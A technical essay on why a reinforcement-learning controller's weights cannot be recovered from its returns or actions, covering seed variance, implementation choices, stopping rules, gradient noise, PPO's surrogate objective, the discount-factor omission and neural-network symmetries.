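Runs of the same algorithm with the same settings can still give very different results. Tanaka and Mahmood's main experiments cover 59 control tasks, with fixed settings for each algorithm. On a pendulum swing-up task from another public library, 30% of PPO runs failed, even after ten million steps each. On a task where a simulated walker has to stand up, returns ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000. Only about a third of the return distributions were compatible with a bell curve, and some had two peaks.

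*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a network trained with PPO to allocate drug doses in simulated trials. At one learning rate, the rate of correct selection ranged from about 0.538 to 0.581 across five seeds. This spread was larger than the test's estimated sampling error, and neither of the two learning rates compared was clearly better.

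Experiments with few seeds can also understate the spread between runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark paper, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of them, the first three runs agreed by chance, and the other 17 revealed a wider spread.

Some methods are less sensitive. Tanaka and Mahmood found that rescaling the signals inside the networks narrowed PPO's spread but had little effect on SAC's. TD-MPC, which also learns a model of the dynamics, had a spread of about 11% on the 21 tasks where PPO had 33%, but its 95th-percentile return was below 200 on 17 of 48 tasks.

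These figures overstate an outsider's uncertainty in one respect. An owner is unlikely to deploy a controller that cannot swing up the pendulum, so the outsider can rule out the failed runs. But if the owner trained several networks and kept the best, the deployed network's seed also depends on that choice.

### Code, optimiser and learning rate

Knowing the name of the algorithm helps less than one might expect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, identified nine features of the standard PPO code that its paper barely mentions or omits, including the rescaling of rewards and states, the initial weights and the falling learning rate. They built PPO without these features and TRPO with versions of them, and trained at least 80 networks for each average return:

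| Simulated robot | TRPO without the features | TRPO with them | PPO without the features | PPO with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Hopper, adding the features raised TRPO's return by 21% and PPO's by 17%, while switching between the two algorithms changed it by less than 5%. The algorithm mattered more on Humanoid, but the largest gain there also came from adding the features to TRPO.

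Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping and, after tuning the other features, got returns of 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, all better than clipped PPO without those features. By contrast, when Schulman and colleagues removed clipping in the original PPO paper, the average score collapsed. PPO can do well without clipping partly because every ratio of new to old probability is exactly one at the start of each round, so clipping has no effect on the first update. The length of that update depends on the optimiser and the learning rate.

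In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, the largest study of such choices, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied more than 50 of them and trained over 250,000 networks on five simulated robots. The learning rate had a very strong effect on return, while the optimisers Adam and RMSprop performed about equally well. Normalising the states was crucial on four of the five robots. Shrinking the last layer's initial weights improved performance on Humanoid by 66%, yet researchers rarely mentioned in their papers how they set the initial weights.

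A setting that hardly affects return can still determine the weights. Apart from the scale of the last layer, most schemes for drawing the initial weights performed alike, so an engineer can pick any of them, but an outsider trying to recover the actual weights can't treat them as interchangeable. In the two-peak example, both peaks have the same height, and the step size determines which one training reaches.

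More recent work has not identified a short list of settings that an outsider could safely ignore. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that on 54 Atari games, the learning rate was the most influential setting for every algorithm tested. On 57 continuous-control tasks, the results were less consistent, and for one algorithm the number of actions planned at a time mattered most on several tasks.

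### Equal returns, different behaviour

Nearly all of these results concern returns or similar scores. If two networks of the same design earn different returns, their functions must differ, and so must their weights or normalisation statistics. But networks with equal returns can also have different functions, as when one swings the pendulum up from the left and another from the right.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten networks on each of 18 simulated tasks with each of two versions of SAC. They ran the trained networks to collect states, then measured how much the networks' action distributions differed in those same states. Both versions achieved high returns overall, but the action distributions differed very widely between runs. On a running task with HalfCheetah's body, three networks started from the same position.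 One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probability distributions and can be large even when two narrow distributions have only slightly different centres. If the centres are 0.1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.01, the divergence is 50, although the typical actions are close. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the actions themselves.

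Training could turn a minor difference in estimated returns into opposite behaviour. SAC favours actions with high estimated returns but also rewards some randomness, by an amount that depends on the temperature, α. In its ideal form, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the estimated return after that action. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 1.0 and 0.9 in one run, and 0.9 and 1.0 in another. With α = 0.01, each run chooses the action with the higher estimate more than 99.99% of the time, so the two runs almost always act differently. With α = 1, each chooses that action only 52.5% of the time.

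Hussing and colleagues prove a bound for finite action sets. If two runs use the same temperature, and it is at least 1/κ times the largest gap between their Q estimates in a state, then the KL divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ. A single run has no access to another run's estimates, but SAC already trains two value networks side by side. Their method, QED, uses the gap between those two networks' estimates as a substitute and raises the temperature when it is large. Across tasks, this gap early in training correlated strongly with later differences between seeds (R² = 0.77).

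QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold and also brought their actions closer together. At the strongest setting, returns dropped by roughly 5% with one version of SAC and more than 10% with the other. The closer agreement between runs helps an outsider only if the owner used such a method, and even then it covers only visited states.

The seed sometimes affects behaviour more than the reward does. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies that reason before deciding whether to act, using two reward objectives and three seeds for each. It measured how much a policy's decisions depended on its reasoning. The first objective gave values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the second gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Runs under the first objective differ by up to 0.18, while the averages for the two objectives differ by about 0.06. Three seeds are too few to estimate either average well,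 but the spread between them shows that a single run can be weak evidence of which reward was used.

### Guessing the default settings

An outsider might try to guess the missing settings, because many teams use public libraries and many users probably leave most of the defaults alone. For example, the official PPO code uses two layers of 64 tanh units and a discount factor of 0.99 for simulated robots. Libraries that closely copy the final version of that code have fairly similar reported results, according to ICLR Blog Track.

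But the outsider would have to guess the library. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five public implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three beat the human benchmark in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. Even the three good implementations differed significantly from one another in nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced the differences mainly to the code.

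An earlier test of DQN, another widely used algorithm, had shown the same kind of problem, even with the same settings in every library. Stable-Baselines3 begins to reduce random exploration immediately, while Dopamine, another library, waits. The libraries also fill in missing game frames differently, and neither difference would appear in an ordinary list of settings.

Scores also depend on the version of the code. For the game Breakout, the ICLR Blog Track lists average scores of about 275 from the original PPO paper, 114 from a later revision of the official code and 409 from its final version. The official code sets the default number of parallel simulations to the computer's number of processors, so the default varies between machines. Stable-Baselines3 is also still changing. Its 1 April 2026 release fixed a bug in one variant of PPO and changed the default settings that its companion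 training package uses for unlisted tasks.

Teams also depart from the defaults on purpose. The published pendulum run used a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,024 steps per simulation, whereas the official code's robot settings are 0.99 and 2,048. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, started from Stable-Baselines3's default PPO settings and changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping, one at a time. Performance after 2.5 million steps differed drastically.

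Default settings are a reasonable first guess, and an outsider could test several combinations of settings by training a network with each and comparing its behaviour with the recorded behaviour. A match would support the guess, but it would not identify the weights.

### What known settings would add

Suppose the outsider does learn every setting except the seed. The unknown controller is then one draw from a distribution that they can sample by training networks with different seeds. If they train 100 networks and all of them swing the pendulum to the left, the original probably does too. If 60 go left and 40 go right, they can estimate the odds but still don't know which way the original goes.

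If the seed is also known, the training run may be exactly repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training robots in simulation, shows this on a hovering task. Five PPO runs with the same seed, in separate processes, produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs that differed only in seed spread widely. Repeatability required a deterministic simulator, and all the runs used the same hardware.

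If only the seed is missing, an outsider could search for it. People tend to pick small or memorable numbers, and *GzDRL* used 1, 5, 25, 42 and 125. If one pendulum run took a minute, trying the first thousand seeds would take less than a day, and a few recorded torques could identify the right one. Trying all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed would take about 8,000 years on one machine. The search also needs exactly the right code and settings, because any mistake in them would make the correct seed produce a different network, and the outsider would reject it.

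Even a controller's owner may be unable to repeat a training run. *Reproducibility*, from the manual for the research library RLHive, notes that a fixed seed usually gives the same result only on the same hardware, even after users turn off some of PyTorch's non-deterministic routines. Full determinism also slows training, by 10 to 30% according to verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, which was written for language models rather than controllers and recommends leaving the feature off in production.

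A seed also cannot recreate data that came from outside the computer. When a network trains on a physical robot, friction, sensor noise and the timing of each command affect what it learns. To repeat that training, an outsider would need the full log of states, actions and rewards in the order the network received them, as well as the initial weights and the optimiser's settings. Telemetry from the finished controller contains none of this, because it is recorded after training ends.

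## When training stops, and why the final weights need not maximise reward

A training run produces a new network with every update, and the owner keeps only one of them. Suppose a 25-round pendulum run improves steadily until round 18, when its average return is −188. Returns are slightly lower for three rounds, peak at −176 in round 22 and end at −204 in round 25. Common stopping rules would keep different networks from this one run:

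| Stopping rule | Network kept | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 25 rounds | Round 25 | −204 |
| Target return of −200 | Round 17 | −195 |
| Plateau: three rounds without a new best | Round 21 | −191 |
| Best checkpoint, saved every fifth round | Round 20 | −190 |
| Best checkpoint, saved every round | Round 22 | −176 |
| Engineer's judgement, such as the smoothest torque | Round 19 | −192 |

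An outsider who could repeat the run exactly, seed included, would still need the rule to know which network the owner kept.

Sometimes the software determines which network is kept after training. According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026), Stable-Baselines3 returns the last network unless the user adds separate test episodes, while Sample Factory and RL Games keep the network that did best in recent training episodes. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. They measured how far the current network's return had fallen below the best so far, as a share of the gap between the best and the average so far. The median fall ranged from 2% on a lunar-landing task to 44% on Walker2d, although these figures include the erratic early part of training.

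Choosing the network by separate test episodes gave a better one than either of the other rules in about 66% of comparisons. Only about 8% were ties, so the choice of rule nearly always changed which network the owner would get.

Which checkpoint looks best also depends on how thoroughly the owner tests. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes five runs that trained controllers to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. Performance got noticeably worse after about 200 episodes in all five. Network 105 did well in its single test during training but dropped the pole in several later tests. After repeated testing, the best network overall was the one from episode 134.

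Networks from nearby rounds of training can also behave differently. In a simulated maze of four rooms, *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) found that PPO had learned to avoid the bottom room by round 60, suffered "catastrophic forgetting" at round 90 and explored one corner too much at round 100. Yet outsiders often cannot find out when training stopped. *SoK* found that papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity frequently omit the length of training or do not justify it.

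### Stopping away from a critical point

Someone who knows J could try to find the weights by solving ∇J(θ) = 0, which for the pendulum controller is 4,481 equations in 4,481 unknowns. The true weights are among the solutions only if the gradient was zero when training stopped, and none of the rules in the table checks this. The extraction method of Sajid and colleagues also assumes that the trained weights maximise the expected return.

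Weights can stop changing while the gradient is still nonzero. The official PPO code, for example, reduces the learning rate to zero by the end of the training budget, so the weights stop changing then whatever the gradient is.

A level return does not prove that training has reached a critical point either. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) tested several methods on a task with one correct action out of 100. A plain policy-gradient method and GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value network, levelled off without getting below about 1% error. If p is the probability of the correct action, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that action's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and reaches zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. These runs therefore stopped improving at points that were not critical.

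A large step size can also keep training away from a critical point. Near a peak with curvature s, gradient ascent with step size η multiplies the weight's offset from the peak by 1 − ηs each step. With η = 0.1 and s = 30, this factor is −2, so the weight jumps to the other side of the peak and lands twice as far away. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) studies this effect in supervised learning, where the loss can keep falling in the long run although training cannot settle at such sharp points.

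Conversely, a small gradient does not guarantee that an optimum is near, because it can also be a sign that the network has become hard to train. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) imitated the changing data of reinforcement learning by repeatedly shuffling the labels of an image-classification task. Deep networks failed to recover their accuracy after the shuffles, and their gradients shrank as depth and width increased.

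### Noise in the gradient

Even a run that reaches a peak will not stay there if its gradient estimates are noisy. For example, J(θ) = −½(θ − 1)² has its peak at θ = 1. If each gradient estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and the step size is constant at 0.1, θ keeps wandering around the peak with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the final weight is the value of θ when training stops.

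In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how noisy the gradient estimates are in PPO and TRPO. They paused training at several points and computed a nearly exact gradient, using ten million recorded steps for the simulated robot Humanoid. They then measured the cosine of the angle between this gradient and estimates from smaller samples, including the roughly 2,000 steps that standard implementations use. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

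At 2,000 steps, the estimates matched the true gradient poorly, especially on harder tasks and later in training. The cosine similarity between them was sometimes zero or negative. The networks kept improving anyway, since many weakly informative updates can add up to progress. But they were still far from the maximum possible reward, so the poor match late in training was not simply a result of having reached it.

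More recent measurements show how the noise depends on the amount of data. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, used about two million simulated episodes to compute each reference gradient on Pendulum and HalfCheetah. They found that the expected cosine closely follows

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of episodes in a batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine with unlimited data. For GRPO without a common rescaling step, c is 1. With episodes of 200 steps, ν averaged 533 on Pendulum and 4,032 on HalfCheetah before the scores levelled off. A batch of 1,024 episodes would then give a cosine of about 0.81 on Pendulum and 0.45 on HalfCheetah, while a batch of 16 would give about 0.17 and 0.06.

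After the Pendulum scores levelled off in some of the shorter tasks, the true gradient shrank and the relative noise rose sharply. This is some evidence that training approaches a critical point. However, every update in these experiments had a length of 0.001, whatever the size of the gradient, so the weights kept moving just as far per update but in an increasingly random direction.

### How much behaviour changes late in training

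The movement can change the actions an observer sees the controller take. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this effect in two game-playing systems, DoubleDQN and R2D2, which estimate the value of every available action and normally take the one with the highest estimate. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2.

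Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. Yet even late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Stopping one update later could therefore give a controller with the same score that prefers a different action in about one state out of 20.

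The changes persisted when Schaul and colleagues fixed the training data, so they do not come mainly from the network generating its own data. They became far less common when a linear function replaced the deep network. In a deep network, an update based on a few recorded steps can also alter the output in many other states.

These percentages do not carry over directly to the pendulum controller, which outputs a continuous torque. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal estimated values, but it would only slightly alter a torque. Schaul and colleagues found fewer switches with an algorithm that increases the gap between the best action and the rest.

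### What PPO optimises instead of J

Noise aside, PPO does not directly maximise J. In each round it maximises a substitute, called a surrogate objective, which it builds from the latest batch. Let ρ be the probability ratio that PPO clips, and  its estimated advantage. The surrogate is the batch average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)Â) + c × entropy

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest limit. The entropy term, which some teams leave out, rewards random actions, with a weight c.

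Clipping can make the surrogate flat where J is not. If an action with a positive advantage becomes 1.3 times as probable, its contribution to the gradient is zero, even if making it still more probable would raise the return. The surrogate also treats the states in the batch as fixed, although a changed controller would visit different ones.

Ilyas and colleagues found that the surrogate matched the true return on Humanoid fairly well early in training. Later, PPO's update direction raised the surrogate but lowered the true return, even when they used far more data than usual. Their runs had no entropy bonus, so the bonus cannot explain the mismatch.

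The value network introduces another error. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, its predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. Wei and colleagues found that on HalfCheetah, PPO's average update was less closely aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, and that heavy reliance on the value network worsened the alignment as training went on. More data cannot remove this kind of error. In the example with a peak at 1, a constant error of +0.2 in the gradient would make training settle at 1.2.

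The target can also move during training, because SAC and similar methods train the controller against a value network and a store of past experience that both keep changing. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that these changes, together with persistent errors in the update direction, can weaken guarantees that training approaches a critical point.

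An entropy bonus moves the optimum even if every estimate is exact. Suppose the best torque in some state is 1 and the reward falls with the square of the distance from it. The best standard deviation for the random torques is zero without a bonus and 0.1 with a bonus coefficient of c = 0.02. At 0.1, the gradient of the original objective is not zero.

The bonus can still affect the controller after the owner removes the randomness at the end of training. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) shows that the bonus can also move the centre of the distribution. It pulls the centre inwards if the code computes entropy after squeezing the action into its permitted range, but has no direct effect on the centre if the code computes entropy before that step. In MyoLeg, a simulated leg task, this pull affected nearly all the measured components of the action. An outsider would need to know where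 the code computes entropy to correct for the bonus.

In the same study, a run without an entropy bonus still had a loss gradient of about 0.001 for the logarithm of the standard deviation late in training, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. So the spread of actions was probably still shrinking, although this result comes from a single seed.

The reward used in training may also differ from the published one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the critical points of J unchanged, but with an entropy bonus it changes the balance between reward and randomness. Clipping rewards can move the critical points even without a bonus. If a designer clipped the pendulum's reward at −10, the reward would be −10 whether the rod passed the bottom at 2 radians per second or at 8.

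Designers may also add rewards for intermediate progress or make the task harder in stages. The LeLaR team adapted only part of its network to the final reward, so there is no reason to expect the whole network to be at a critical point of that reward.

### An update that is not a gradient

Discounting creates a more basic problem, which would remain even with unlimited data and perfect value estimates. The gradient of J is

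∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return from taking action aₜ in state sₜ and then following the controller. The discount factor enters this formula twice. Inside Q, it reduces the value of rewards that come long after the action. The outer factor γᵗ reduces the weight of actions taken late in the run, because J counts their consequences for less.

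Most implementations leave out the outer factor, with good practical reason. At γ = 0.9, the factor falls to about 0.5% by step 50 of the pendulum's 200 steps, so the true gradient would give almost no weight to most of the balancing. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular library. All eight left the factor out, but only one of the corresponding papers mentioned the omission.

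Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Their example has two states. In the first, action 1 leads to the second state and action 2 ends the run, with no reward either way. In the second, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns nothing, and the run ends after either action. The controller has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. It chooses action 1 with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

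The discounted return is J = γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), so both components of its gradient contain γ. Leaving out the outer factor removes γ only from the component for the later action:

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)

F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

If F were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁. But the first is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and the second is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ everywhere when γ is below 1, so no function has F as its gradient.

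The update can even lead to the worst possible controller. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, one weight sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ is zero. Always choosing action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100, while always choosing action 2 earns −1, then 2, then −100. Only the first reward counts towards the discounted return, so action 1 is better with or without discounting. But the shortened update counts the choice in the second state in full. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). Their sum, −2p(1 − p), is always negative, so p falls towards zero and the total reward falls towards −99, the lowest possible. The weight decreases forever and never reaches a critical point.

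These results concern exact updates averaged over whole runs. They do not cover methods with entropy bonuses or stored experience, or rule out a gradient for PPO's surrogate within a single round, where the batch is fixed. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice.

Their formula suggests that the omission does no harm when one set of weights is best from every state. They show that F is a weighted sum, over all states, of the gradient of the expected return from each state. At such a set of weights, all these gradients are zero, and so is F. One example is the linear controller with gain 0.618, which is best for every x. In a scalar example, *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) likewise found that weighting the states incorrectly slowed training but did not prevent it from converging. The argument does not apply to a network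 that has to trade performance in some states against performance in others.

An outsider who knew that the owner used the shortened update could solve F(θ) = 0 instead of ∇J(θ) = 0, but training might not have reached a solution. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that existing convergence proofs require a smoothness condition that standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

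### Whether near-critical weights are good enough

The critical-point approach might only require the weights to be close to a critical point. An observer who wants to predict actions can accept a small error, and Wei and colleagues found that the true gradient shrank late in training on Pendulum.

For this to work, a small gradient has to imply a small error in the actions. Let θ\* be the nearest critical point. Suppose the gradient at the end of training is at most ε, J curves downwards by at least μ in every direction throughout the region between θ and θ\*, and the action in any state changes by at most L per unit change in the weights. Then

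‖π_θ(s) − π_θ\*(s)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ\*‖ ≤ Lε/μ

If Lε/μ is below the tolerance ψ, the critical point predicts the controller's actions well enough in every state.

For the one-weight linear controller, the cost C(k) is lowest at k = 0.618. If training stops at k = 0.5, the slope of C there has magnitude about 0.89, and the curvature between the two gains is at least 6.1. The bound therefore limits the error in the gain to 0.146, and the true error is 0.118. For x between −1 and 1, the error in the action is no larger than the error in the gain. The cost is only 3% above the minimum, but every action is 19% too small, so a nearly optimal return does not show that the actions are equally close to optimal.

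Gradient domination guarantees that weights with a small gradient have a nearly optimal return, but not that they are close to θ\*. Predicting actions requires a limit on how flat J can be, and the smoothness assumption used by Wei and colleagues only limits how sharply J can curve.

For most networks, μ is zero in some directions. Some of these flat directions are harmless because moving along them leaves the controller's function unchanged. Others change its behaviour without changing its return, as on the CartPole plateaus. The gradient on those plateaus is exactly zero, but the bound still does not limit the error in the actions.

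The outsider would also have to pick the right critical point, and the pendulum's leftward and rightward solutions both qualify.

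## Why one input-output function fits many sets of weights

Suppose an outsider ignores the reward and learns the controller's exact action in every possible state, which is more than any recording could supply. Those actions still would not determine the weights.

A cart that balances a pole is a better example than the pendulum, because two of the pendulum's inputs, cos β and sin β, depend on each other. The cart's controller has four independent inputs (the cart's position, the pole's angle and their velocities) and one output, the push on the cart. With two hidden layers of 64 units, it has 320 weights into the first layer, 4,160 into the second and 65 into the output, for a total of 4,545.

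### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the symmetries of common network components, and three kinds matter for this controller.

If all the units in a layer apply the same function, reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up its inputs and the order doesn't affect the sum. A layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹.

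Tanh units also allow sign flips, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights changes nothing:

3 tanh(2x − 1) = −3 tanh(−2x + 1)

ReLU units allow rescaling instead. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number cancels the effect:

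3 ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.3 ReLU(20x − 10)

| Symmetry | Cart controller with tanh units | Cart controller with ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | (64!)² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷⁸ orders | The same |
| Sign flips | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations | None |
| Positive rescaling | None | 128 scale factors, each any positive number |
| Together | (64! × 2⁶⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10²¹⁶ copies | Infinitely many copies |

All these copies act identically, so they earn the same return under any reward. If one of them satisfies ∇J(θ) = 0, they all do. The ReLU copies form continuous families, so at typical weights J is exactly flat in at least 128 directions.

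Those directions also limit the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the function. To estimate it, one computes the derivative of the output with respect to every weight at many inputs, stacks the results in a matrix and takes its rank. Each scale factor removes one dimension, so the ReLU controller's functional dimension is at most 4,545 − 128 = 4,417. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that some settings of the weights reach the corresponding maximum in every ReLU network whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units.

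Rescaling can change the size of a single ReLU weight without changing the network's function, so that size is uninformative on its own. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) uses the product of the weights along each path through the network. In the example above, this product is 6 both before and after rescaling. The cart controller has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 paths from an input to the output, plus others that start at a bias.

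Normalising the inputs, as the official PPO code does, adds another ambiguity. Doubling both the number that divides the cart's position and the first-layer weights on that input leaves the actions unchanged, unless the code also clips the normalised inputs. Even a perfect record of actions would not be enough to separate the normalisation statistics from the first-layer weights.

### Units and connections with no effect

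Stock and Gribonval point out that if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any value without changing the function.

A ReLU unit can also be dead, meaning that it outputs zero for every input. This happens to a unit in the second hidden layer if its 64 incoming weights and its bias are all negative, because it receives only values that are zero or positive. Small changes to those 65 numbers, or any change to the outgoing weight, then have no effect on the network's output. The functional dimension drops by 65 rather than 66, because rescaling had already made one of these 66 numbers redundant.

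Every first-layer unit with a nonzero incoming weight switches on for some inputs. If the cart never produces those inputs, the unit is still dead in practice, like the second unit of the two-unit network in runs that start at a positive x.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetries" for everything beyond reordering and rescaling. Besides dead units, they describe pairs of units in consecutive layers that are never on together. For example, let the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let a second-layer unit compute

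ReLU(h₂ + w h₁ − 1)

When x is positive, h₂ is zero and the second-layer unit stays off for any w of zero or less. When x is negative, h₁ is zero, so w is multiplied by zero and has no effect. The network's output is therefore the same whether w is −1 or −1,000.

Other hidden symmetries involve whole layers. A later layer may switch off for exactly the inputs that an earlier layer's weights separate, so the network's output doesn't reveal those weights. A layer's outputs may also always satisfy some linear relation. For instance, if two units always give equal outputs, shifting weight in the next layer from one to the other doesn't change the network's output.

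To see how common such symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialised networks for each of several architectures. With three hidden layers of the same width as the input, 25% of networks reached the maximum dimension at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five such layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. The method can underestimate the dimension but not overestimate it, so the true shares may be higher. The cart controller has fewer layers than any of these networks, so it should be more likely to reach the maximum, but these networks were untrained, and training could raise or lower that likelihood.

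### Reversing several units at once

Functional dimension reveals only continuous symmetries. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example of a different kind, with two inputs and three hidden units. The first network computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

and the second computes

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

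The two networks give the same output for every input, for example −6 when x₁ = x₂ = 0 and −2 when x₁ = x₂ = 3. But when both inputs are zero, all three hidden units are off in the first network and on in the second.

The example relies on the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Reversing one unit changes the output by a linear term, and here the three linear terms add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs. Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetries beyond reordering, rescaling and obvious redundancies such as duplicate units. These extra symmetries also require a coincidence among the weights, and arbitrarily close to any set of weights is another whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling.

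This small example contradicts a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues use to prove their main theorem. Grillo and Montúfar later gave a more general proof that explicitly excludes such cancellations.

### When the function does determine the weights

A set of weights is identifiable if every other set that gives the same function is a reordered and rescaled (or, for tanh, sign-flipped) copy of it. Mathematicians have proved that many networks have identifiable weights.

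The oldest results are for tanh networks. Grillo and Montúfar recount that in 1992 Héctor Sussmann gave conditions under which minimal networks are unique. A network is minimal if no smaller network computes the same function. A minimal network has no unit with a zero outgoing weight, no unit with a constant output and no two units that are the same up to sign, because deleting or merging such units would give a smaller network that computes the same function.

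Sussmann's result covers networks with one hidden layer. For deeper tanh networks, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that two networks with the same function must have the same architecture, and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. This requires only a few generic conditions, which almost all weights satisfy, according to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023). The official PPO code uses tanh units for simulated robots, so Fefferman's theorem is relevant to many real controllers. For almost all weights, the 5 × 10²¹⁶ copies of the tanh cart controller are the only networks that compute its function.

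ReLU networks are harder to analyse. Their functions consist of linear pieces that meet at creases, where some unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit with incoming weights w and bias b switches where w·x + b = 0, so the position of its crease determines w and b up to a common factor. A second-layer unit's crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's crease, and these bends show which layer each unit belongs to.

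In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry to state a condition for recovering a network. Every unit's crease must cross the crease of every unit in the neighbouring layers, and each flat piece must correspond to a single on-off pattern of the units. For the cart controller, that means 64 × 64 = 4,096 crossings. According to Grillo and Montúfar, the argument still does not determine on which side of its crease each unit in the last hidden layer is active, as in Ramakrishnan's example.

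Other theorems show that identifiable weights exist for whole classes of architecture. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved this in 2020 for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, although they compared only generic sets of weights. Their theorem does not cover the cart controller, which widens from 4 inputs to 64 units. Grigsby and colleagues' theorem covers the controller because it applies when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.

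Grillo and Montúfar removed most of the remaining restrictions. If the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is an open region of weight space in which every set of weights is identifiable, even when compared with non-generic sets. But they list the size of that region as an open question, so their theorem does not show whether a given trained controller lies inside it.

They also show that removing every unnecessary unit does not guarantee identifiability. Suppose two units in the last hidden layer, with outputs h₁ and h₂, are on for everything the previous layer can send them. They then act as linear functions, so a network can mix them:

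a h₁ + b h₂ = a (h₁ + 0.1 h₂) + (b − 0.1a) h₂

The first unit's incoming weights can change so that it computes h₁ + 0.1h₂, and the outgoing weights can change to keep the network's output the same. The second unit can add a multiple of h₁ in the same way, which gives two continuous symmetries besides rescaling. These symmetries reduce the dimension of the set of functions by two, whereas removing any unit would reduce it by at least three. A smaller network therefore can't compute most functions of this kind.

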